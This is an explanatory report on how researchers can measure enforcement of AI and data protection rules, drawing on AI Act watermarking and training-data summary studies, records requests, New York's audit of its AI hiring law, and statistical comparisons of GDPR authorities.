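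In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) checked 50 widely used AI image generators against the EU AI Act's labelling rules before those rules took effect in August 2026. They found adequate watermarking, meaning a mark that software can read, in 38% of the generators and adequate visible labelling of deepfakes in 8%. None of the 50 was breaking the rules at the time, so the figures are a baseline. Repeating the test on the same generators would show how much the law has changed their practices.

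The Act requires the provider of a generator to mark its output in a machine-readable way, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Rijsbosch and colleagues accepted a visible label only if it was in the picture itself, because a notice on the website is lost when somebody shares the image. This reading is reasonable, but the Act does not prescribe a method of labelling. If a picture comes straight from a generator without a visible label, that does not prove the provider broke the law, since disclosing a deepfake is the deployer's duty.

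Invisible marks are harder to check. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Meta described using an invisible watermark but had not shared the model that detects it, so outsiders could not verify this. About 190 signatories of the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling have since committed to providing detection systems, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). But the Act does not require an independent audit of the marks, a common test for them, or a detector outside the company's control. Researchers can still generate a few hundred images, crop and compress them, and count how many the company's own detector recognises. They should also test photographs taken by people, because a detector that labelled every picture as artificial would otherwise score 100%.

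Counting the code's signatories is no substitute for checking whether they comply. In July 2026 the Commission judged the code adequate for meeting the labelling duties, but *Watermarking* (2026) explains that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so researchers who found an unmarked image in October would have had to establish when the company released the system before judging whether it had complied.

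### Summaries of training data

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, so that authors and others with rights in that content can defend their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must cover. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one.

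A team in Dublin has been searching for these summaries since the winter, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports the first search, which used search engines, AI search tools, model repositories, legal pages and technical reports. It found no summary from any of the six prominent providers the team tried first (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI). Later counts come from two AI Accountability Lab pages, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and *GPAI Training Transparency*.

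| Date | Summaries found | Models that seem to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4, plus a similar document from Microsoft | Not counted |
| March 2026 | 4 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Companies published more summaries around August 2026, when enforcement had begun but the AI Office had not yet punished anybody. This is good evidence that companies respond to the prospect of enforcement, although the researchers may also have become better at finding the summaries. Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put theirs on dedicated pages that the team says it came across almost by accident.

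The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share of models with one did not rise. If each summary covers one model, the share was 66% in August (39 of 59) and 63% in December (80 of 126). The number of models that need a summary is uncertain here too, because the law does not require a new one for every variant of a model. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not need its own if it is only a modified Luna. The laboratory counted such models separately. Google publishes single documents for whole families of models, and 14 of the 46 missing summaries are Google's. If the family documents covered all 14, the December share would be 71%.

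Blankvoort and colleagues also graded the summaries on 242 questions drawn from the Commission's template, such as whether the provider's name and contact details are present. A good answer scores 1, a partial one 0.5 and a poor or missing one 0, and important questions count for more. In the first round, the Swiss model family Apertus scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had not labelled that document as a summary under the Act, so it may have scored poorly because it was not written to meet the template. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people scoring separately.

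In December, small and open projects still had the best grades. The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August, the laboratory had found that most providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. It had also found that none listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the template asks for this. An author could not tell from such a summary whether a model was trained on a particular book or blog.

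A low grade does not show that a company broke the law, because the scoring treats the template's optional questions as compulsory and relies on the team's view of what counts as "sufficiently detailed", the Act's own phrase. The AI Office can ask a company which data it used and which models share that data. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, a week earlier than a trade site had reported. Outsiders can grade companies this way only where the Act requires them to publish something, and providers meet most of its other requirements in confidential documents.

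## Agency records and official audits of enforcers

An enforcer's internal files cover the complaints that staff closed, the reasons they noted and the inspections they planned, most of which never appear in a published decision. Anyone can ask for these records under a freedom-of-information law, but agencies refuse many requests. Official auditors have a legal right to see the records. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published an audit of how New York City enforces its hiring law.

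### Requesting a case log

A case log records each complaint an authority receives and its outcome. Researchers can use it to measure most of the stages between a breach and a published decision, but it omits breaches that nobody reported. Suppose a log lists 400 complaints, from which the authority opened 60 cases, imposed 12 sanctions and published five decisions. The authority opened a case for 15% of complaints, imposed sanctions in 20% of those cases and published decisions on 42% of the sanctions.

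The rules for requesting records depend on the agency. Regulation 1049/2001 covers EU bodies such as the Commission and the EDPB. Any EU citizen or resident can use it without giving a reason, and the body has 15 working days to answer, with one possible extension of another 15. National laws cover national data protection and market surveillance authorities, and New York State's Freedom of Information Law covers New York City agencies.

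These laws generally give access only to existing documents. If a researcher asks an authority how many AI complaints it dropped for lack of staff, it can truthfully reply that no document contains the number. Researchers therefore need to know which records an agency keeps, and staff manuals and audit reports often name them. For example, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for cases under New York's hiring law, so researchers can now request it by name.

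A request to a data protection authority might read:

> Please send me the following fields from your complaint register for every complaint received between 1 January and 30 June 2026 and filed under "automated decisions" or "artificial intelligence": case number, date received, sector of the organisation, date closed, outcome code and closure reason. Please also send the list of outcome codes and their meanings. I do not need any names. If you cannot export these fields, please send the document that staff use to track complaints.

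Most of these fields probably exist, because the authority needs them to manage its own work. A six-month period keeps the job small, and leaving out names removes the most obvious privacy objection. Without the list of codes, an entry such as "closed, other" would be useless. The filing categories are the weakest part of this draft, because a complaint about a credit refusal may involve AI even if no one filed it that way.

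The last sentence of the draft is meant to prevent a refusal on technical grounds. Under EU case law, the contents of a database count as an existing document only if staff can extract them without a substantial investment. The EU General Court considered this test in *eClear v Commission* (2025), a dispute over customs classification decisions.

The reasons for closing cases are harder to get if officials write them as free text full of personal details. A researcher can ask for every tenth closure note, up to 50, with the names blacked out. The researcher should set the selection rule, because an agency that picks its own examples will probably pick tidy ones. If 20 of the 50 notes mention a lack of staff, the share among all closure notes is probably between 28% and 54%. Internal notes are better evidence of staff shortages than letters to complainants, because an authority has little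 reason to admit a shortage to them.

Few agencies will release next year's inspection plan, because the companies on it could prepare. Researchers have a better chance of getting last year's plan, along with a list of the inspections that took place. Comparing the two shows what the agency dropped when time or money ran short.

### When an agency refuses

Agencies tend to rely on a few standard grounds for refusal. A narrower request can often avoid them.

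| Ground for refusal | Documents it usually affects | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation is under way | Letters and evidence from an open case | The number and age of open cases, or the same letters after the case closes |
| Commercial interests | A company's answers and technical documents | The authority's own letters, with technical passages blacked out |
| Personal data | Complaints, names of junior staff | Dates, sectors and outcome codes |
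| Internal deliberation | Draft decisions, memos between officials | Final policies, staff instructions, statistics |
| Too much work, or no such document | "All files on AI" | One month of records, or one named register |

New York's public records law exempts many internal memos from disclosure, but not statistical or factual tables or instructions to staff that affect the public. EU bodies must release a document if an overriding public interest requires it, even when the release would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests. This override does not apply when the release would harm the protection of personal data or public security. In cartel, merger and state aid cases, however, the EU's courts let the Commission presume that releasing the file would do harm, without checking each document. The Commission may well ask for the same presumption in its AI Act cases.

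An applicant whom an EU body turns down must ask the same body to reconsider, and can go to court only if that body refuses again. A mistake at this stage can cause a request to fail. In a dispute over documents about food additives and enzymes, part of the request went unexamined because it covered a very large number of documents. The case then depended on a follow-up application made too early and on whether there was any decision to challenge, according to the headnote of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 4 June 2026* (2026). The appeal alone took almost a year, so even a researcher who wins may get the documents too late to use them.

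Some refusals to release documents are unlawful. The European Network of Ombudsmen's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1031/23* (2025) summarises a ruling that annulled the European Parliament's refusal to give its former vice-president Eva Kaili certain documents. The court held that access would not undermine the protection of court proceedings. The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU bodies, and complaints are free. The Ombudsman can inspect the disputed documents but cannot order their release. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Data Protection Board's refusal to give public access* describes a complaint about the EDPB's refusal to release preparatory documents for its guidelines on international data transfers.

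An official who lawfully refuses to release letters because they belong to an open investigation has confirmed that the investigation exists. Suppose a researcher asks an authority in each of the 27 EU countries whether it has opened any investigation under the AI Act. Twelve say no, four say yes, five refuse to answer because it could harm ongoing investigations, and six never reply. Between four and 15 of the authorities have therefore opened an investigation. If all five refusals refer to real investigations, the minimum rises to nine. But officials sometimes give this reason as a precaution, so a careful researcher would count only refusals that mention a specific file toward the minimum.

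An authority may refuse a request for records without having anything to hide, and it may fail to answer only because one person handles all the requests. If it replies that it holds no such document, it may have received no complaints, or its staff may have received them and written nothing down.

### What complainants can see

People who have complained to an authority often have documents that the public cannot get. The GDPR requires authorities to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their complaints, and complainants can compare these replies with their own letters. A researcher who gathers 50 such files, with the complainants' consent, can see how long authorities took and what they asked the companies. These files may not be typical, because people who keep their papers and agree to share them probably had long and bitter disputes, and noyb, a privacy group with a large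 collection of files, chooses its cases for their legal importance.

Lisa Ballmann, from Innsbruck, filed a complaint about Meta, and the Irish authority led the investigation under the one-stop-shop. Some other authorities objected to its draft decision, so it referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a binding decision. Grant Thornton's *General Court of the European Union* recounts that Ballmann asked the Irish authority for the objections and the file and received neither. Ballmann then asked the EDPB, which replied that a complainant was not a party to its proceedings. The EDPB later released some of the documents but still denied that its decision could adversely affect the complainant.

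The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person a right of access to "his or her file" at an EU body, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy. In *Lisa Ballmann v European Data Protection Board* (Case T-183/23), the EU General Court had to decide whether this right covered a complainant. According to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 138*, the court noted that no legal text regulates or limits a complainant's access to the EDPB's file, and the EDPB confirmed this at the hearing. On 16 July 2025 the court annulled the EDPB's refusal to give access.

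The judgment is under appeal as Case C-627/25 P. The European Commission argues that the General Court was wrong to recognise a general right to see all the documents behind a binding decision, whether or not that decision affected the complainant, according to MLex's *EU Commission's pleas published in data access appeal at ECJ* (2026). The argument has some force, because a binding decision settles a dispute between authorities and does not order the complainant to do anything. But the outcome largely determines what the complainant gets.

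If the judgment stands, researchers will benefit only indirectly. The right belongs to the complainant and covers only files at EU bodies, so national law still governs access to national authorities' files. Only a small share of complaints reach the EDPB as disputes. But the objections in those files would be valuable, because they record one authority's criticism of another's draft. An official who wants a higher fine has to explain why the lead authority's proposal is too low, a criticism that officials may be too polite to make in an interview.

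Complainants will probably have less access to files under the AI Act. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about an AI system, but national law determines what they can then see. For general-purpose models, only companies that build products on them have a formal right under the Act to complain to the AI Office. A member of the public who writes to the Office about a chatbot may find it hard to argue that any file is "his or hers".

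### What the AI Act keeps confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The rule protects trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, public and national security, and criminal or administrative proceedings. Researchers who ask for a company's technical documentation, its test results or its answers to the AI Office's questions are therefore likely to be refused.

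The rule protects information that authorities obtain in their work, which leaves room for requests about their own conduct. An authority would struggle to argue that the number of complaints it received, the date it closed each one or the number of staff who handle them is a trade secret. It could still claim that releasing such figures would weaken its inspections, for instance if they showed that it had never inspected a bank. Such a refusal is worth challenging, because the same reasoning would let any authority conceal that it was not enforcing the rules.

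Article 78 also requires authorities to delete the data they have collected once they no longer need it for its original purpose. If researchers follow the usual advice to wait until a case closes, a company's documents may therefore be gone by the time they ask. It is safer to send a request early, accept a refusal and ask again as soon as the case closes. The authority's own letters and decisions should survive longer, since national archive rules normally cover them.

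Researchers can also ask the European Commission for records. The Act requires market surveillance authorities to report to the Commission every year on prohibited practices and the measures they took against them, and member states must report the fines they imposed and any related litigation. The Commission will then hold comparable documents from all 27 countries, which a researcher can ask for with one request in one language. Before releasing a national report, the Commission would normally consult the country that wrote it, which could object on one of the grounds in the regulation.

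The Act also creates an EU database of high-risk systems, and most of the database will be public. Providers must register their high-risk systems, and public authorities must register their use of them. Private employers and banks that only use a system do not have to register. Researchers will therefore be able to list the CV-sorting products on the European market but not the companies that use them. The list should still help, because researchers could ask an employer about a particular product instead of about "AI" in general.

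High-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, go into national registers. Those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and the responsible supervisors can see. Entries there are shorter and leave out the description of the data a system uses. Outsiders will therefore have no official list from which to count or sample police and border systems, which can do some of the worst harm. They can still send requests to individual police forces, read procurement notices or talk to defence lawyers, but none of these gives a total. A complete count would have to come from supervisors or an official auditor with the right to see the files.

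### The audit of New York's hiring law

The audit of Local Law 144 (report 2024-N-6) covers July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt describe its methods in some detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for a consultancy that sells advice on such laws, so they have some reason to make enforcement sound imminent.

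The Comptroller's staff interviewed people at the department, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and the city's human rights commission. They read the department's policies and its data on telephone inquiries, and they searched discrimination cases and consumer complaints that federal agencies had handled for possible violators. They also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints, and saying they had a problem with an automated hiring tool.

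DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to the wrong agency, and they told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Staff failed to record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The test calls were useful because the auditors knew which complaints the log should have contained, so they could notice omissions that someone reading only the log would have missed.

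A researcher with no legal powers could copy much of this method by making the calls, noting the times and requesting the log for those days. Twenty calls would be enough to show a serious fault, since a properly run system would be very unlikely to lose 15 of them by accident. Test calls take up operators' time, so the researcher should keep the number small and tell the agency afterwards.

The department itself had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Hoodline is a local news site that uses AI to help write its articles, but other accounts are consistent with the figure. In September 2024 a spokesperson told Columbia News Service that there had been none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating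 AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a briefing by two employment lawyers, reports "very few". Timko and Schmidt write that many complaints were unresolved or badly reviewed. Two complaints can hardly be described as many, so they may be including the telephone inquiries.

Misrouted calls explain only a small part of the shortage of complaints. If three-quarters of real callers had also been misrouted, two recorded complaints would imply about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. More likely, few people complained because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them or that the law exists. The Comptroller's staff criticised the department for never investigating why.

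### One problem or seventeen

The department had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the employers posted the results.

Seventeen potential violations do not necessarily mean 17 companies in breach, because one poor audit can break several requirements at once. But the two reviews disagree badly even if some companies had several problems. If the 17 problems were at 17 different companies and included the one the department found, the reviewers would have agreed on 16 of the 32 companies. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be about 0.06. If the problems were at only nine companies, kappa would be about 0.15. In an academic study, researchers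 would normally revise their codebook after agreement this low.

The department had a rough codebook in its Enforcement Workbook and had arranged for technical help from the Office of Technology and Innovation. According to DLA Piper, it used neither when it decided whether a company had broken the law. This may explain much of the gap, because a reviewer without a checklist can easily note that an audit exists and look no further. Some of the gap may also come from a stricter reading by the Comptroller's staff, since the rules on data leave auditors a lot of freedom. The 17 are correctly called "potential" because nobody with the power to decide has ruled on them.

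The figures cannot be used to estimate how many New York employers break the law. The 32 names came from lists of employers that had already published a bias audit. The lists were compiled by the American Civil Liberties Union and by researchers at Cornell University, whose search is described in *Null Compliance*. They therefore left out any employer that used a hiring tool and published nothing, which is the clearest breach of the law.

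Checking only these companies also gives employers a reason not to publish audits, since officials may review a published audit but will check a company that publishes nothing only if somebody complains. The department could reduce this problem by choosing some of the companies it checks at random from large employers that have published nothing.

### The department's reply

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is true only in a narrow sense. The department received two complaints and then inspected only companies that had published audits, so it would not have seen widespread non-compliance if it existed.

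The claim about resources has more support. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues", had received no new resources for the task and had chosen to educate employers first. The testimony came a little over five months before the audit was published, so it was not an excuse invented in response to the public findings. It does not explain why the department made so little use of the help available from the technical office.

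Mayuga also listed the department's efforts to publicise the law, including meetings with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups. The Comptroller's staff called the outreach minimal. Both may be right, because the only events listed on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page in August 2026 were three meetings in May 2023, before enforcement began. By August 2026, the page also told people which three failures they could report and linked to an online form.

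The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full, including better routing of complaints, staff training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools under review. It accepted one in part. Timko and Schmidt name three things it would not fully do: study why so few people complain, set up ways to find violations nobody has reported, and fully investigate the 17 potential violations. The last seems to be the recommendation it accepted in part, since the department said it might look into some of the 17.

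Nearly all the recommendations the department accepted would improve how it handles the cases it receives. It rejected the ones that would have shown how many cases never reach it. That may have been sensible for an agency short of staff, but it means that a better complaints system will still provide little information about how many employers comply.

### What has happened since

The administration that gave the reply has since left office. In January 2026 Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The city has since given the department more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. These additions weaken the earlier argument about resources.

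The department quickly became more aggressive. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a lawsuit to shut down a food delivery company, a settlement of more than $5 million with delivery platforms, and a judgment of over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. None of these cases involved automated hiring tools, although Local Law 144 covers employment agencies too. An agency that can win judgments of this size within weeks of a change in leadership probably has the capacity to bring at least a few cases under that law.

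There are some signs that the department wants to enforce the law. Around the beginning of October, Levine set out an AI strategy that relies on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's main interests and advised companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. As of early December 2026, however, no penalty under Local Law 144 appears to be public. A bill that council member Julie Won introduced in May would create an office within the department to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. According to Hoodline, the office would not impose penalties itself.

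Outsiders can check whether the department has kept its promises by requesting its records. The Comptroller normally asks an audited agency to report within 180 days on what it has done about the recommendations. Outsiders could request that report, if the department sent one, along with the 2026 complaint log and any workbooks that staff have filled in since the audit.

### The city's own AI tools

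The Comptroller has also audited New York City's own use of AI, and followed up three years later. The first audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and examined a sample of agencies, including the police, the schools and the child welfare service. It found that the city had no "effective AI governance framework", as quoted in City & State (2023).

The follow-up found that, as of April 2026, the city had only partly implemented the recommendations. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools. But some of the risk assessments were voluntary for agencies, and the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used. It still had no complete inventory of those tools and no formal way for the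 public to raise concerns.

The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have been reporting more honestly or using more AI, and a self-reported list cannot show which. The city can order its own agencies to answer. If it cannot get a full list even from them, a list of private employers' hiring tools that depends on voluntary reporting is likely to be far less complete.

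A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to examine the city's tools and set up a complaints process. The law set a June 2026 deadline for the office. As of August, the city had budgeted six posts for it but had announced nothing further about its work.

### What auditors can and cannot establish

An auditor can see far more than a journalist or an academic. The Comptroller's staff could compare the department's conclusions about 32 companies with the evidence it had used, and could find out that a workbook existed but nobody had filled it in. Interviewees were unlikely to volunteer that, and published decisions would not have shown it. The audited agency can also reply in writing, so readers can see which facts it disputes. Here, the department disputed the amount of non-compliance but accepted most of the criticism of its procedures.

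Auditors usually test whether an agency followed its procedures, partly because they can check this objectively. But an agency can follow its procedures and still enforce a law badly. If the department had filled in a workbook for each of the 32 companies and consulted the technical office every time, it would have passed that part of the audit but still missed every employer that published nothing. Conversely, an agency with chaotic files might scare a whole industry into compliance with one well-chosen lawsuit. The Comptroller's verdict that New York's system is "ineffective" is therefore not necessarily a measurement of what employers do.

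Auditors also depend on what the agency wrote down. They cannot recover a conversation that nobody logged, and where the department's records omitted the nature or outcome of a complaint, its staff could only try to remember. The test calls worked well because the auditors created the evidence themselves. They could have tested inspections the same way, for example by giving the department a few fictitious bias audits with known faults and counting how many it found. This would have shown whether the department's reviewers or the Comptroller's were closer to the truth about the 17.

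Auditors choose their subjects and have an interest in finding faults, since few people would read a report that found none. The Comptroller is a state official and the department belongs to the city, so neither answers to the other. This independence makes a cover-up unlikely, but it also gives the Comptroller little reason to dwell on what the recommendations would cost the city.

European audit offices have less freedom to do the same with data protection authorities. The GDPR requires these authorities to be independent and allows financial control only if it does not affect that independence. An audit office can therefore count an authority's staff and ask how they spend their time. But if it reread 32 of the authority's cases and announced that 17 organisations had probably broken the law, the authority could object that the auditors were trying to direct its decisions.

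## Comparing authorities and applying data protection findings to AI law

The audit of New York's hiring law covered one agency, so it cannot show how another agency would have enforced the same rules. The GDPR allows that comparison because authorities in 30 countries enforce the same text, with very different results. In 2025 the Slovak authority imposed 542 fines, while the Irish authority imposed four. Researchers who can explain these differences may also be able to predict how the AI Act will be enforced, since it too leaves most enforcement to national bodies.

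### Regression with thirty countries

A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay the same. A simple model of authorities would be

log(fines) = a + b<sub>1</sub> log(budget) + b<sub>2</sub> log(staff) + b<sub>3</sub> log(complaints) + error

If b<sub>1</sub> were 0.5, an authority with a 10% larger budget would impose about 5% more fines than one with the same staff and caseload.

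Studies of GDPR fines have tended to model individual fines instead of authorities. Ruohonen and Hjerppe suspected that unequal resources affected fines, but their model in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* represented differences between countries only with a label for each one. It therefore could not separate the effect of an authority's budget from the effects of its habits or the size of the companies in its country.

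A statistical model comparing national authorities would have very little data. With 30 countries, a single factor has to account for about 13% of the variation in fines to pass the usual 5% significance test. If a factor really accounted for 20%, researchers would miss it about three times in ten. Budgets and staff numbers also rise together, because authorities spend much of their money on salaries. If the correlation between them were 0.9, separating their effects would be about as hard as estimating the effect of one of them alone from six countries.

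Caseloads are hard to compare because, as IAPP notes, authorities define a complaint differently. For 2019, the Dutch authority reported 27,854 complaints and the Belgian authority reported 331, although the population of the Netherlands is only about one and a half times that of Belgium.

Comparisons between authorities also depend on which outcome researchers choose, such as the number of fines or their total value. For its report *5 years* (2023), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, collected every authority's budget. In 2022 the Dutch authority had €28.3 million, the French €24.3 million and the Irish €23 million. In 2025 the Dutch authority imposed fines worth €1.2 million, the French €487 million and the Irish €531 million. Slovakia's authority, with a 2022 budget of €1.7 million, imposed a larger number of fines than the other three combined.

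An authority's budget can also grow because it has more cases. The budget of Ireland's data protection authority grew from under €5 million in 2016 to €23 million in 2022, while it was supervising most of the large American technology companies. Researchers using a regression could mistakenly attribute fines to the budget when they resulted from the companies' choice of headquarters. They can reduce this problem by comparing each authority with itself before and after a budget rise. Seven years of data from 30 countries would give 210 rows, but a country that rarely fines in one year rarely fines in the next, so the rows are not 210 independent observations.

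### Budgets and reprimands up to 2022

ICCL found that the combined budget of the data protection authorities, excluding the British one, doubled from €167.1 million in 2016 to €337.6 million in 2022. (Another page of the report gives €326.7 million for 2022.) Yet the EDPB's register of cross-border decisions contained only 49 orders to comply and 28 fines by the end of November 2022. ICCL concluded that a lack of money was probably not the main cause of weak enforcement against large technology companies.

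The budget figures show that governments gave the authorities more money. But workloads also grew after 2018, and ICCL did not measure them. The register leaves out purely national cases, which make up most of the authorities' work.

ICCL's best-known figure is that 64% of 159 enforcement measures were mere reprimands. That would be about 102 reprimands, but adding the orders and fines gives 179 measures. The 159 is probably the number of decisions, some of which combined a reprimand with an order or fine. If so, reprimands were about 57% of the measures, and fewer than 64% of the decisions ended with a reprimand alone.

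ICCL also reported that the other authorities had overruled six of Ireland's eight decisions (75%). Ireland led many of the cases against the largest companies, where other authorities had the most reason to object, so the percentage does not show how Ireland would compare with Germany or France on similar cases.

### Looking for combinations of conditions

Fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin, suits small samples better than regression does. The researcher looks for combinations of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome, whereas regression estimates the average effect of each factor. If two authorities are active for different reasons, the method can identify both sets of reasons.

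Sivan-Sevilla's *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* scores data protection authorities on how broadly they supervise and how readily they punish. Seventeen of 31 national authorities and one of 16 German regional authorities, Hamburg's, gave complete answers to its survey. The score for breadth runs from 0 to 4, with one point each for accepting complaints from people who were not themselves affected, having to deal with every complaint, starting investigations on its own initiative, and widening investigations beyond the original complaint. The score for punishment reflects, for example, whether an authority fined companies without a prior warning.

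The scores are rough. Twelve of the 18 authorities got no point for having to deal with every complaint, although the GDPR requires all of them to handle complaints.

Sivan-Sevilla tested four conditions: how often newspapers wrote about data protection, how many technical experts each authority had, whether it said its resources were sufficient, and whether its budget depended on the fines it collected.

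The first step is calibration, which turns each number into a degree of membership in a set, from 0 (fully outside) to 1 (fully inside). For the set "authorities with many experts", Sivan-Sevilla put the lower limit at two experts, the midpoint at six and the upper limit at 12. A standard formula fills in the rest:

membership = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2.94d</sup>)

Here *d* is the distance from the midpoint, as a fraction of the distance between the midpoint and the limit on that side. Poland had 11 experts, so its *d* is 5/6 and its membership is 0.92. Belgium had five, so its *d* is −1/4 and its membership is 0.32. The limits are a judgement, informed by former officials who had told Sivan-Sevilla that six experts were enough to take on complex technical cases. If the midpoint were 4.5, Belgium would count as having many experts.

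Next comes the truth table, with one row for every possible combination of conditions. Each authority goes into the row that fits it best. The researcher then calculates how consistently the row goes with the outcome:

consistency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x*

Here *x* is an authority's membership in the row's combination, which is the lowest of its memberships in the individual conditions, and *y* is its membership in the outcome. The sum covers all 18 authorities, but those with a low *x* hardly affect it. Poland has an *x* of 0.92 in the first row below, and its supervision score of 3 gives it a *y* of 0.81, so it lowers the consistency slightly.

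The table uses the study's scores and leaves out media attention, which played no part in the results for wide supervision.

| Many experts | Enough resources | Budget depends on fines | Authorities | Consistency with wide supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | France, Poland, UK | 0.90 |
| No | No | No | Belgium, Czech Republic, Netherlands, Romania | 0.95 |
| No | No | Yes | Slovakia | 0.81 |
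| No | Yes | No | Austria, Cyprus, Estonia, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Slovenia, Sweden | 0.68 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Bulgaria, Hamburg | 0.57 |

The other three possible rows are empty. To pass, a row must have a consistency of at least 0.8 and must not fit narrow supervision almost as well. The first three rows pass, though Slovakia's barely does.

In the last step the researcher simplifies the rows that passed. The second and third rows differ only in whether the budget depends on fines, so that condition drops out. Two combinations remain, and each is "sufficient", meaning that authorities with that combination nearly always supervise widely:

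- many experts, enough resources and a budget that does not depend on fines
- few experts and too few resources

### What the combinations explain

The first combination is unsurprising, since an authority with staff and money can supervise widely. However, 12 of the 18 authorities scored above the midpoint for supervision, so there is a 27% chance that three picked at random would all have scored above it.

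Sivan-Sevilla calls the second combination puzzling. One possible explanation is that wide supervision leads authorities to report a shortage of resources. The survey asked authorities whether their resources were sufficient, and one that accepts complaints from anybody and opens its own investigations may well answer no because it has taken on so much work.

The two combinations cover about 60% of the outcome. They leave out Estonia, Hungary, Latvia and Slovenia, which supervised widely, had few experts and did not complain about resources. No combination explained how readily authorities punished.

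Sivan-Sevilla then compared what 15 authorities said they did with their records for 2019 and 2020, using investigations as a share of complaints and fines as a share of all enforcement measures. Strategy and practice diverged in Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Romania, all of which had few experts and too little money. (The paper's text also lists Slovakia, but its results table does not, and Slovakia's record matched its strategy fairly well.) Sivan-Sevilla argues that a lack of resources kept these authorities from acting on their plans.

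That explanation fits the investigations, because none of the four authorities investigated more than a fifth of its complaints, but it does not fit the fines. The Czech authority described the most lenient approach possible on the study's scale, yet 83% of its measures were fines, the highest share of any authority, though that was only about 19 out of 23. The study counts any large gap between strategy and practice as divergence, so it groups an authority that was harsher than it claimed with ones that were softer.

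In the study's formal result, dependence on fines matters only for Bulgaria, but the budget data suggest a wider link. According to the survey, the authorities in Bulgaria, Hamburg and Slovakia had budgets that depended on fines. They were also the only three of the 15 with both an investigation rate and a fine rate above 45%. Slovakia and Bulgaria top noyb's later ranking of authorities by the share of cases that end in a fine, although that ranking partly covers the same years. Three cases cannot prove that a financial interest makes an authority stricter, but researchers should record how each AI Act authority is funded.

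### Reports by national experts

Numbers don't show differences in national law, so some comparisons rely on an expert in each country. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's study of GDPR enforcement at work, *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025), draws on experts from ten EU countries, who describe enforcement as limited and uneven. Most decisions concerned older practices such as camera surveillance, monitoring of work email and GPS tracking of company vehicles.

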